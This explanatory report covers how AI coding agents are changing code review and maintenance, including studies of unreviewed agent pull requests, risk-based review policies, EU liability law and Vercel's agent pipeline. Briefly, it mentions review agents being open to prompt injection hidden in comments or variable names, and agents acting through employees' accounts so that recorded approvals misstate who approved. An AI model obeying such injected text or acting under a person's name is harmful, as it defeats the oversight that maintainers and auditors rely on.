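# Software Maintained by AI Agents: Delegated Review and Code No Maintainer Reads

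## How changes enter a project, and how agents changed the workload

Software maintenance keeps a program correct, secure and usable once people depend on it. It includes fixing faults, closing security holes, adapting old code to new systems and adding what users ask for. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes into a project and responsibility for its condition. Some maintainers are volunteers on free software projects, and others are employees on a company's product team. Until recently, both did the job in much the same way, by reading changes other people proposed and deciding whether to accept them. Coding agents are programs built around a language model that can edit files and run commands. Since 2025 they have written a growing share of proposed changes. Other agents have begun to sort, test and review these proposals, and some code now reaches users without any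 person having read it.

### One fix, from report to release

Suppose a calendar program shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change in spring. A user describes the problem in an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of faults and requests. A maintainer reproduces the fault and marks it as worth fixing, which may take weeks in a popular project with a long backlog. A developer makes a copy of the code to work in, finds the function that converts times, changes four lines and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. He then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that stays open to discussion and checks until somebody accepts or closes it. The main part of a PR is the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes.

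Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. A CI run can include tests, a check that existing features still work, a scan for security holes, and a check that the change fits with the rest of the project (Kumari, 2026, *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*). If CI fails, the developer corrects the code and tries again. If it passes, a second developer reads the diff, asks why the test covers only one time zone, and approves the change once the first developer has added another. A maintainer then merges the pull request, accepting it into the project's main code, and the fix goes out with the next release.

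Projects differ in how much of this they require. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which 75% of GitHub projects required peer review of every contribution and over 90% had set up CI. But a reviewer can approve a change with a click, and while the platform records who approved it and when, it cannot record how much of the code that person read, if any.

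### What review is for

Most people think first of finding defects as the purpose of code review, and the evidence that review does this is old. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan introduced formal inspections, with fixed roles and a meeting, in 1976 and reported that they could catch up to 80% of errors before testing began. Votta later found that reviewers discovered most defects while reading alone to prepare, and that the meeting added little. That result helped lead to the lighter review now used in pull requests, which reviewers do separately and in writing.

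To check security, the reviewer does the same thing but assumes that somebody supplies the awkward input on purpose. The reviewer also checks that the calendar fix follows the project's standards and handles time the way the rest of the program does, so that the next developer does not find two conventions for the same thing.

The remaining purpose of review is to share knowledge, which is easy to overlook because it leaves nothing in the diff. Kamalı and colleagues list mentoring and the spread of architectural knowledge alongside finding defects. After the calendar fix, two people know where the program converts times and what breaks the conversion, so either can act if the same function fails again while the other is on holiday. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) calls this a side effect that nobody designed, and says teams learned how their systems fitted together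 because they had to read each other's changes. A tool that found every defect would therefore replace only part of review.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs as a loop. The language model only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls it writes, and adds each result to the text the model receives on its next turn. Given the calendar issue, an agent might search the repository for time-conversion code, open three files, write a test that reproduces the fault, and confirm that it fails. It might then edit the function, run the whole test suite, find that the edit has broken the export feature, and edit again. Once the tests pass, it writes a description and opens the pull request. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, describe the same sequence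 for new features, from a request in ordinary language to a finished pull request, with minimal human intervention.

The loop corrects only the errors its feedback reveals. If no test covers the week in autumn when the clocks go back, a fix that breaks that week will still pass. The loop is also easy to copy, so a developer can run ten at once, each on a different issue.

### From vibe coding to agents that open pull requests

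In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He meant telling a model what to build, accepting whatever it produces and no longer reading the diffs, and he had throwaway weekend projects in mind. Tools capable of more than weekend projects arrived around the same time. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues date Cognition's Devin to November 2024, the Cursor and GitHub Copilot agents to about January 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex to May 2025.

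By mid-2025, coding agents were opening pull requests by themselves. Up to November 2025, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted 9,428 pull requests written mostly or wholly by agents in 489 popular Python projects. About 77% were merged, but the merge rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, so agent-written pull requests varied in quality and in the kind of task.

Automated review arrived at almost the same time as automated code writing. GitHub's *Copilot code review now generally available* (April 2025) reports that over a million developers had tried the company's review agent in just over a month of public preview. By 2026, agents wrote nearly all the code for some teams, including one at OpenAI that wrote none by hand.

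### How much agents write and review

The best-known figures come from companies that sell the tools. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The Decoder adds that human developers then review the code, while Keegan's *🤖 75%* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that all of it is "approved by engineers". An engineer can approve a change without reading every line of it, and Google has not said how much its engineers read.

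By October Pichai himself had dismissed the measure as "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code, Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports. He offered outcomes instead, saying that in the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* points out that these numbers cannot show how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. Four weeks is also too short to reveal faults that take months to surface.

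GitHub, which hosts most of the pull requests that researchers study and also sells Copilot, has figures for the whole platform. According to @IT's account of its annual Octoverse report, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, when the monthly count reached 110 million. In February, people and automated rules merged 83% of agents' pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of other pull requests. By September, the rate had risen to 90% for agents and was still 86% for the rest. The rise could equally reflect better code or less scrutiny, and the merge rate alone cannot show which.

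An outside count is lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests at the end of November and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. Its separate count for October, across 32 programming languages, gave 30.1%. These figures are minimums, because Amplifying can count only the marks that agents leave in public and misses agent work that developers submit under their own names. They are also unreliable, because some of the weekly series fall by 99% within a month, which looks more like broken detection than like developers abandoning a product. The safest estimate is that agents write between a fifth and two fifths of pull requests, though only GitHub's own report supports the upper figure.

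The only figures for reviews come from GitHub itself. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. The one-in-five figure is a share of reviews, not of pull requests, and many of the changes Copilot reviewed will also have had a human reviewer. Copilot posts no comments in 29% of its reviews.

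### Why reading became the bottleneck

Review used to keep pace with writing because, as Osmani puts it, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An illustrative calculation shows what happens when that stops being true. Suppose a team has 7 engineers, each engineer's agents open 20 pull requests a day, and reviewing one takes 15 minutes:

7 × 20 × 15 minutes = 2,100 minutes = 35 hours of reading a day, or 5 hours for each engineer.

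That leaves three hours of an eight-hour day for deciding what to build, directing the agents and talking to users. Hiring does not reduce the review load per person, because every new engineer adds another 20 pull requests a day, each of which takes 15 minutes to review. Requiring two people to approve each change would double the load to 10 hours. The load can only fall if there are fewer pull requests, reviews are quicker, or some changes are not read by any person.

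Fifteen minutes may also be too low an estimate. Osmani cites results from Faros AI, which sells software that measures engineering teams and tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Pull requests became 51% larger on average, median review duration rose 441.5%, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged with no review. If reading time grew only in proportion to size, the 5 hours would become about 7.5. The 31.3% is a relative rise, so it could mean an increase from 10% of merges to 13%, or from 40% to 53%. Kamalı and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, reach a compatible conclusion from the research literature: AI assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than half, but the time spent coordinating integration grows faster than individual output, and AI-generated contributions go through more rounds of review than human ones.

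Osmani attributes the extra time to reviewers having to reconstruct why an agent's change looks as it does. When a person writes a change, the reviewer checks reasoning that the author has already done and can defend. An agent may also have weighed alternatives, but the tools usually discard that record once the diff exists. Osmani thinks better tools can fix this by attaching a log of the agent's decisions to the pull request. That would shorten the reconstruction, though someone would still have to read the log.

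Most projects are far from this point. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a dataset of agentic pull requests in which the median repository had one or two in three months. At that rate, a maintainer can read every line with little extra work. The shortage of reading time affects the minority of teams that run agents all day and popular open-source projects that receive work from other people's agents.

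### Four things "unread" can mean

Strictly, unread code is code in use that no person has read, whether or not agents have reviewed it. People also use the term loosely for several situations that carry different risks but often look alike in a project's records.

| Condition | What happened before the merge | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Read line by line | A person went through the whole diff | An approval, or only a merge if the reader was the developer who ran the agent |
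| Skimmed with supporting evidence | A person looked at a summary, the test results and the riskiest parts | The same |
| Reviewed only by agents | One or more review agents examined the diff; no person did | A bot's comments or approval, or an outside tool's result |
| Reviewed by nobody | CI ran, at most | A merge |

Osmani works in the second way on his own open-source projects. He has two agents sort a batch of incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones they rate as safe and reads the risky ones carefully. Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer whom Osmani describes, works mostly in the third way. Chen builds alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day, which would take 10 hours to read at 15 minutes each. He has largely stopped reviewing code. Instead, he carefully writes detailed plans beforehand and has an automated gate check the result.

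Platforms are making agent-only review easier to set up. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots open, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. A project can also require a person's approval. If it does not, one company's product may both write a change and be its only reviewer. Osmani warns that models from the same family tend to share blind spots and confidently agree in the same places.

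The table also shows how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Amplifying examined 268 merged agentic pull requests from the summer of 2026, leaving out small personal projects, and found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. Help Net Security reports that in 78.9% of agentic pull requests, a single developer reads the agent's code, fixes it and merges it. The developer who prompted the agent may have read all the code without filing a review. But GitHub records edits and merges, not reading, so a developer who corrected three lines may or may not have read the other three hundred. The 56% is therefore an upper bound on unread changes in Amplifying's small sample only if every recorded human review involved reading the code.

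## Deciding which changes a person must read

A team whose agents write more code than its members can read has to choose what to leave unread. Maintainers follow one of three policies. Some have a person read every change before the merge. Others require this only for riskier changes, so a person reads a change to the login code but not a spelling correction. A few require no human review and trust tests and review agents to stop bad changes.

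A team that has decided which changes a person must read still has to decide who merges them. Vercel, a web-hosting company, has a person merge what its agents prepare. LLVM, a compiler project, bans agents from acting in its spaces without human approval, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Under either rule, the person can still merge or approve a change without reading it. The same paper collects 44 documents that take a position on the future of pull requests, and only one supports dropping human review altogether. The practice may be more common than that count suggests, because a team that has stopped reading changes has little reason to announce it.

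### Shapiro's levels of automation

In January 2026 Dan Shapiro, the chief executive of Glowforge, proposed a scale for AI-assisted programming modelled on the levels of driving automation. Although called the "five levels", it has six, numbered zero to five. The first three columns below follow Willison's summary in *The Five Levels* (2026), and the last adds what each level implies for reading code.

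| Level | Shapiro's name | Division of work | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | The model completes lines or supplies snippets | Each suggestion |
| 1 | Coding intern | The model writes unimportant snippets and boilerplate | All of it |
| 2 | Junior developer | A person and the model program together | Every line |
| 3 | Developer | The model writes most of the code and the person reviews full time | Diffs, all day |
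| 4 | Engineering team | People work on specifications and plans and agents do the rest | Plans and test results |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Specifications go in and software comes out | No code |

Levels 0 to 3 assume that a person reads everything. At level 4 people may still read code but don't have to, and the OpenAI team that made human review optional is at this level. Level 5 rules out reading code. StrongDM's rules, which Willison quotes in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), forbid people to review code. Shapiro knew of only a handful of people working at level 5, all in teams of fewer than five.

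Shapiro's scale has no level for reading by risk, because it describes how a developer works, and a risk policy can treat two changes from the same developer differently. The software developer James Phoenix comes closer in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, where he argues that the level depends on the repository. He works at level 4 on his own projects, where strict type checks and behavioural tests run on every change. On a client's old code, which has no types and unreliable tests, he drops to level 2 with the same model in the same week. This is one practitioner's experience, and he sells a book on the subject. But it fits how agents work, since an agent can correct only the errors that its checks reveal. The argument also applies within a repository. A developer could work at level 4 on a calendar program's well-tested date functions and at level 2 on its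 untested import code.

### Sorting a change by risk

Four questions do most of the sorting, and the answers can differ sharply for changes that look alike in a list of pull requests.

A person should read changes to code that checks passwords, grants permissions, moves money or stores personal data, almost regardless of their size. This is also where practitioners most often want a human reader. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads with the help of language models. It quotes one rule that requires a person to write any change to security, authentication or core data structures and a lead engineer to review it. A project can enforce part of such a rule automatically by listing the sensitive files and requiring a named person to approve any change to them.

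Whether a person must read a change depends partly on how far a fault in it would spread. In the calendar program, only one screen uses the function that picks a colour for birthdays, but reminders, exports, shared calendars and the weekly view all use the function that converts times. Counting the places that depend on the changed code gives a rough estimate of the spread, though it misses other companies' programs that rely on the same behaviour.

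Whether a person must read a change depends partly on whether the maintainer can undo its effects. Reverting a bad colour takes a minute. But if an agent writes a routine to delete duplicate appointments, and the routine wrongly treats weekly meetings as duplicates, reverting the code only stops further deletions. Users need a backup to get their meetings back. Reverting code also can't unsend emails or make a leaked password secret again.

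Whether a person must read a change depends partly on whether some test would fail if the changed lines were wrong. Overall coverage can be high even if no test would catch a mistake in the four lines that changed. For the calendar fix, the tests need to cover the week in autumn as well as the one in spring.

A person should read any change that looks risky on even one criterion, because averaging the criteria would let good test coverage offset the deletion of users' data. The size of a change is a weak guide to its risk, since one reversed comparison can make every private calendar public. An agent sorting the changes can catch risks that a list of files misses, but it may accept the author's claim that a change is harmless. It is safer to apply fixed rules first, then let an agent raise the risk rating but never lower it.

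Projects already seem to sort changes in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues also examined pull requests from 2,860 GitHub repositories that use agents. Among projects that merge some changes without human review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (changes to code structure that should not alter behaviour) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates were only 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that projects sort agents' work by perceived risk. If so, the high rate for tests is a concern because a bad test, though it harms no user directly, lets later faults through. A project that relies on tests to decide which changes can skip human review therefore has good reason to review the tests themselves.

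None of the four questions is about whether an agent wrote the change, and the evidence so far gives little reason to add that one. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched 37,623 pull requests for security smells, which are patterns such as a password written into the code. Some of the pull requests came from five agents, and the rest were a matched set from people. The odds of finding a smell were about 37% lower in the agents' code. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which later developers changed agents' code less often than people's, but a larger share of those changes were corrections. A smell is also only a pattern that a scanner can recognise, so code without smells can still have other faults, such as a calendar that shows the wrong hour.

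### When reading pays for itself

A simple rule can put the answers together. As an illustration, suppose a maintainer reads a change only when

p × d × L > the cost of reading

Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, d is the chance that a reader catches it when the other checks do not, and L is the loss if the defect reaches users.

If a change to the code that synchronises calendars between devices has p = 0.02, d = 0.3 and L = $50,000, reading it is worth 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $300. Half an hour of a developer's time might cost $50, so a person should read the change. For a documentation fix with p = 0.001, d = 0.3 and L = $500, reading is worth $0.15, less than the cost of one minute of that time.

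Almost no change in the guesses would alter the documentation result, but the synchronisation result is sensitive to p. Reading synchronisation changes is no longer worthwhile once p falls below about 0.0033, a sixth of the assumed figure, and few teams know their rate of serious defects to within a factor of six.

A team could estimate p × d directly, without knowing p or d separately, by picking changes at random from those that passed every other check, having someone read them carefully, and counting how often the reader finds a serious defect. But gathering enough evidence to justify skipping costs much more where a mistake would do more damage. With L at $50,000 and reading at $50 per change, skipping is right only if p × d is below 0.1%. When n readings in a row find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so the team would need some 3,000 clean readings, at a cost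 of $150,000. By then it would probably have moved to a newer model with a different defect rate. For documentation, with L at $500 and reading at $5 per change, 300 clean readings would be enough, at a cost of $1,500.

The value of d can also vary for the same reader. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied describe skimming when the queue grows and trusting code more because it looks polished. If a tired reviewer finds nothing in 300 changes, a team following the rule would conclude that reading is worthless, even though the problem may be how the reviewer read. L is uncertain too, because an average loss is hard to estimate when most of it can come from one rare disaster unlike any past incident.

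The rule also leaves out what developers learn by reading. A developer who reads the synchronisation change and finds nothing wrong will still be better placed to catch a fault in the next one, but the formula doesn't count this benefit. Agarwal and colleagues propose a loop in which shallow review limits reviewers' skill and so weakens later reviews. They present it as a hypothesis drawn from practitioners' accounts, and nobody has tested it as a whole. If it is right, d will fall as a team following the formula reads less, and the lower d will lead the team to read even less.

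### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes the most direct published case against requiring people to read changes. He argues that agents can now do everything review is for, that having people check agents' code is a dead end, and that requiring people to read routine changes is already not worthwhile. He reports no new experiment and relies on earlier studies and reasoning.

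Monperrus's claim that agents can meet every goal of review is most convincing for project standards. Automatic tools have long enforced layout and simple conventions, and a language model can extend this to naming and to the usual way of calling a library. Monperrus anticipates the objection that an agent may not understand the long-term design well enough to see that a change duplicates something or blocks a later extension. He replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom catch such problems, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews should catch them instead. This is a fair reply for a company that holds architecture reviews, but a small open-source project may have no architecture review other than the maintainer reading the pull request.

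Monperrus's evidence about finding defects does not fully support his conclusion. He points out that the best agents resolve over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python projects. But an agent succeeds there by writing a fix that passes the project's tests, and reviewers are most needed for the faults that tests miss. He also cites work in which models' review comments matched those of trained people on part of the material, and a 2015 Microsoft paper reporting that code reviews there seldom catch deep errors in logic. But if human reviewers rarely find deep faults, an agent that only matches them will not find many either. Monperrus answers the objection that a model may silently approve a faulty change by proposing that several independent agents should have to agree and that each should be able to abstain, but this helps only to the extent that their mistakes are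 independent.

He addresses that difficulty in his discussion of security, conceding that a model may overlook the same vulnerabilities it tends to write. He proposes using a reviewer model that specialises in security. A different model should reduce the overlap, but he does not measure how much remains. He also concedes that review agents, unlike human readers, are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a comment or a variable name, and he says no complete defence exists. By his own account, then, agent review adds a weakness in security, where a missed fault can do the most harm.

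Monperrus proposes sharing knowledge by having agents write explanations and update the documentation at every merge. A developer could then look up how time conversion works, which is more than many projects offer today. But if nobody has read the documentation, nobody will be able to act when the function fails, and the gradual loss of understanding is one of the main dangers of unread code. Monperrus accepts that informal knowledge and team culture may suffer, and recommends pair programming and structured mentoring to compensate, though both take up some of the hours that dropping review would save.

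Monperrus gives two reasons for calling human review of agents' code a dead end. The first is that people lack the capacity to read it all. This is true for teams that run agents all day, but it leaves open how much they should read. The second is that review gives no real assurance, because people approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He may be right, but the only source he cites for this is the 2015 Microsoft paper, which cannot establish the claim because it was written a decade before agents opened pull requests.

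The remaining claim, that the costs of human review now exceed its benefits, means that d has fallen close to zero for routine changes because agents catch nearly everything a reader would. Monperrus gives figures for the costs, such as the 10% to 15% of working hours that developers at large organisations spend on review, but none for the defects that only a person would catch. A longer draft of *The End of Code Review* leaves to future research how agents compare with human reviewers at finding defects and whether several agents fail together. Without those results, nobody can say that the costs now exceed the benefits.

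He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, which would make them easy to audit. But the same model can produce different comments when run twice on the same change, which is why Phoenix repeats his agents' reviews.

Monperrus's proposal is more moderate than his title. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes whose requirements no agent has seen. He reverses the default of a conventional risk policy, in which people read a change unless it qualifies as safe. Agents would approve a change unless it crosses a risk threshold or they report uncertainty. The difference matters most when an agent is confident and wrong, because it then raises no flag and nobody reads the change.

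Monperrus's answer to the objection about ethics also depends on agents flagging whatever they find doubtful. A change that collects more data about users might pass every technical check and still betray their trust. He would leave that judgement to the people who write requirements and monitor the released product. But monitoring may catch the problem too late for users whose data the program has already collected.

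### Who reads agents' pull requests

Several groups have searched project records for signs that review of agents' code has become a formality. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 25,264 pull requests that Copilot, Codex or Claude Code opened between May and July 2025. Developers had merged or closed all of them, in 2,361 repositories. A single developer both reviewed and edited 78.9% of the pull requests. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the pull request and changed nothing, and only 11.3% involved two or more people.

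Raida and Hou sorted pull requests into five patterns, none of which is for a pull request that nobody reviewed. Their method for identifying participants also counts people who only merged or closed a pull request. By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests from 2025 had no record of human review.

Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that involved several people. These similar rates don't establish whether a second reviewer affects the outcome, because single reviewers mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled fixes. The figures also stop at the merge, so they don't show whether a second reader prevented later faults.

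For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars and kept the 9,799 that had at least one human comment. They inspected 717 of these by hand, with two people classifying each one. Of the 353 rejected pull requests in that sample, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for ordinary project reasons, such as duplication, a newer version of the same change, or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

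So a rejection rate is a poor estimate of p. Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799, but if the sample is typical, only 13% to 25% of the total failed on their merits, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were failures. Tests or reviewers caught those faults, whereas p is the rate of faults that only a careful reader would catch, which nobody has published.

Of the 364 merged pull requests in the sample, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested a revision or edited the code. The share varied widely by agent. Reviewers requested or made changes in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests, but in only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex may have written code that needed no correction, or reviewers in the projects that used it may have checked less carefully. Peralta and colleagues warn that the agents worked in projects with different habits.

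A person who comments on a pull request may not have examined the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that about 26% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests from people. In repositories that received both kinds, 58% of the reviewed pull requests from agents and 53% of those from people had comments from agents only, so agent-only review was common whoever wrote the code.

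Both main samples may predate the agents now in use. Raida and Hou stopped at July 2025, and Peralta and colleagues used data that researchers collected from GitHub during 2025. Agarwal and colleagues followed their repositories until February 2026. They found that more than half of merged agentic pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for changes written by people. The median time to merge an agentic pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, compared with about eight hours for people's changes.

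Most of that review came from the developer who had set the agent to work. Averaged over projects and the whole period, the pull request's author was the only person involved in 40.1% of agentic pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Whether this is more oversight or less depends on whether the agent counts as the code's author. If it does, the developer is an independent reader, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's code does. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking his own work. He probably knows better than anyone what the change should do, but he shares any misunderstanding that went into the request.

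Agarwal and colleagues also mention a conflicting study by Yu and colleagues, which found that the same reviewers approved more agent code and commented less as time went on. Both results could be true if more changes are getting a reviewer but each reviewer is looking less closely. A recorded review would then be weaker evidence that someone had read the code carefully, and Monperrus would be partly right about rubber-stamping even though the number of unreviewed changes is falling.

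### Who answers for code nobody read

European Union law does not require a person to read code before release. It places responsibility on the business that puts the product on the market, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or a network. As adopted, it applies its reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reporting duties also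 cover products already on sale. The 72-hour notification must describe, as far as the company knows, the general nature of the vulnerability and what the company has done about it, which is harder if no one there has read the code before. The act will also require regular security tests and reviews, but it does not require people to carry them out.

The act treats open-source projects more lightly. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the act. An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They are exempt from the act's administrative fines, which for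 manufacturers who breach the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers harm to individuals and treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A person who suffers injury, damage to property or loss of private data must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Having an engineer read the code therefore helps the company only by making a defect less likely, and is not a defence in itself. The company is also liable for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale, so every fix an agent merges into a released product can create new liability.

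Records still matter in such a case, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it doesn't. But approvals may be poor evidence. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that used recorded approvals to demonstrate compliance while agents acted through employees' accounts. When agents can do this, an approval under an employee's name doesn't necessarily mean that the employee even clicked the button.

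The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. The exemption does not cover a business that builds on their work. If a company includes a volunteer's calendar library in a product it sells, the company can be liable for a defect in the library, even if an agent wrote the faulty lines and neither the volunteer nor anyone at the company read them.

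## Sorting incoming issues and contributions

Open-source maintainers receive bug reports, feature requests and patches, often from strangers. Triage is the work of sorting them, which means deciding whether a reported bug is real, whether someone has already reported it, whether the project wants a requested feature, and whether a patch is worth the time to review. Coding agents have increased the number of submissions, since anyone can now produce a plausible patch in minutes, and some maintainers have started using agents themselves to help with triage.

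### Why outside patches became costly

The team behind the note-taking app Joplin explains in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that a stranger's contribution was a net gain when it took longer to implement than to review, and that AI-generated code has reversed this.

Some invented numbers show how coding agents can turn reviewing strangers' patches from a net saving of time into a net loss. Suppose a fix would take a maintainer four hours to write, a stranger's version takes half an hour to review, and half of such patches are good enough to merge. Each review then takes half an hour and saves an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 hours. Now suppose the maintainer's own agent can produce the same fix with 10 minutes of prompting and 30 minutes of review. A merged patch from outside then saves him only 40 minutes. If he can merge one in ten, each review saves an average of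 4 minutes but still takes 30. Three quarters of the patches would have to be good enough to merge for the time saved to equal the time spent reviewing.

The calculation leaves out what maintainers can learn from a patch about users' problems, and the chance that its author will later help run the project. Much of the disagreement between maintainers is about how much these are worth.

Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, counted two pull requests a week to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. He works at Greptile, which sells a review agent and runs it on OpenClaw's pull requests, so his employer benefits if maintainers feel swamped. At 15 minutes each, 3,400 pull requests would take 850 hours to judge, or a full working week for about 21 people.

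OpenClaw merged about 48% of pull requests before the spike and under 9.3% after it. The earlier rate rests on very few cases, since only about two pull requests arrived each week. If the later rate stayed near 9% in the busiest weeks, when 3,400 arrived, OpenClaw merged around 300 a week, up from about one. The additional pull requests therefore included useful work, but it was hard to find.

Some of the volume was plainly waste. One contributor submitted 106 pull requests in a day, a median of three seconds apart. More than ten people independently tried to add support for the same search engine, four of them under the same title, and six separately fixed the same bug in another search feature. Extra copies of a good patch don't help the project, whatever caused them. Bathija blames contributors' reliance on the same few coding agents, but popular projects received duplicates before agents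 too, and he gives no earlier figure for comparison.

### One request through Vercel's factory

Vercel's AI SDK is a library that lets programs use language models from many providers. Grammel and Dodds (2026) report in *Building a software factory for AI SDK* that it had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. They responded to the backlog with a software factory, a chain of agents that takes a request through triage, implementation and review. Each agent has one narrow task and works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a malicious issue can do. Both Grammel and Dodds write for Vercel, which sells the hosting that the factory runs on.

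On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from the SDK's OpenAI web search (issue #17898). A classification agent labelled the issue a feature request and posted its reasons. An analysis agent then checked that the feature was missing by writing a probe, a short program that looked for the blocked-domains setting in the current code and failed when it did not find it. Probes take little effort and can catch requests for features that already exist, but a probe can also fail because it looks in the wrong place.

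The analysis agent then wrote a specification for an optional setting, `blockedDomains`, that the SDK would pass to a matching field in OpenAI's interface. The agent confirmed that the setting fit the way the SDK connects to providers and would not break existing programs, and it listed the documentation that would need changing.

Another agent wrote the code and opened a pull request. To show that the feature worked, it ran a real OpenAI search with wikipedia.org blocked and confirmed that the search could not reach the site. A review agent then approved the feature, rating it as fully implemented, with no performance risk and low risks of side effects and of breaking older programs. Grammel read both this evidence and the code, then merged the pull request.

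The factory then prepared backports, which are copies of a change adapted to older versions that people still use. The one for version 6 went smoothly. The change did not fit version 5 cleanly, so the agent committed the conflicting code, labeled as such, then worked out a fix and pushed it 17 minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both backports. Grammel and Dodds say the team used to skip backports because resolving such conflicts was not worth the effort.

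In this account no maintainer acts until the code is ready to merge, so Grammel was deciding whether the SDK should have the feature while judging the code. That is harmless for an optional setting that mirrors one the provider already offers. But if a request would change the design's direction, the maintainer first considers it as a finished and tested pull request, which is harder to reject than an idea.

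### What the closed issues show

After just over four weeks, the factory's agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests the project merged each week. The factory accounted for over 75% of the issues closed in July. Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, and open bugs fell by about a quarter.

The 75% is a share of closed issues, not of all issues. If a project with 1,000 open issues closes 40 in a month and agents close 30 of those, the agents' share is 75% and 960 issues remain. Grammel and Dodds blur this distinction in their introduction when they write that the factory closes 70–80% of issues. The fall to 844 is a better measure of progress, and a respectable drop for a project that receives over 100 new issues a month. Grammel and Dodds give no later count for the 800 pull requests.

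Vercel sorts every run of the factory into one of four outcomes, and only a success can ship. In a flawed run, an agent produced the wrong thing, so the team improves the agent's instructions or adds a test case that will catch the mistake next time. A blocked run lacked something in its environment, such as a password for an outside service, and the team supplies it. A manual run reached a step that the team had reserved for a person, and the team considers whether the agents have improved enough to remove that restriction. Grammel and Dodds don't publish the share of runs with each outcome, which would show how much attention the factory still needs.

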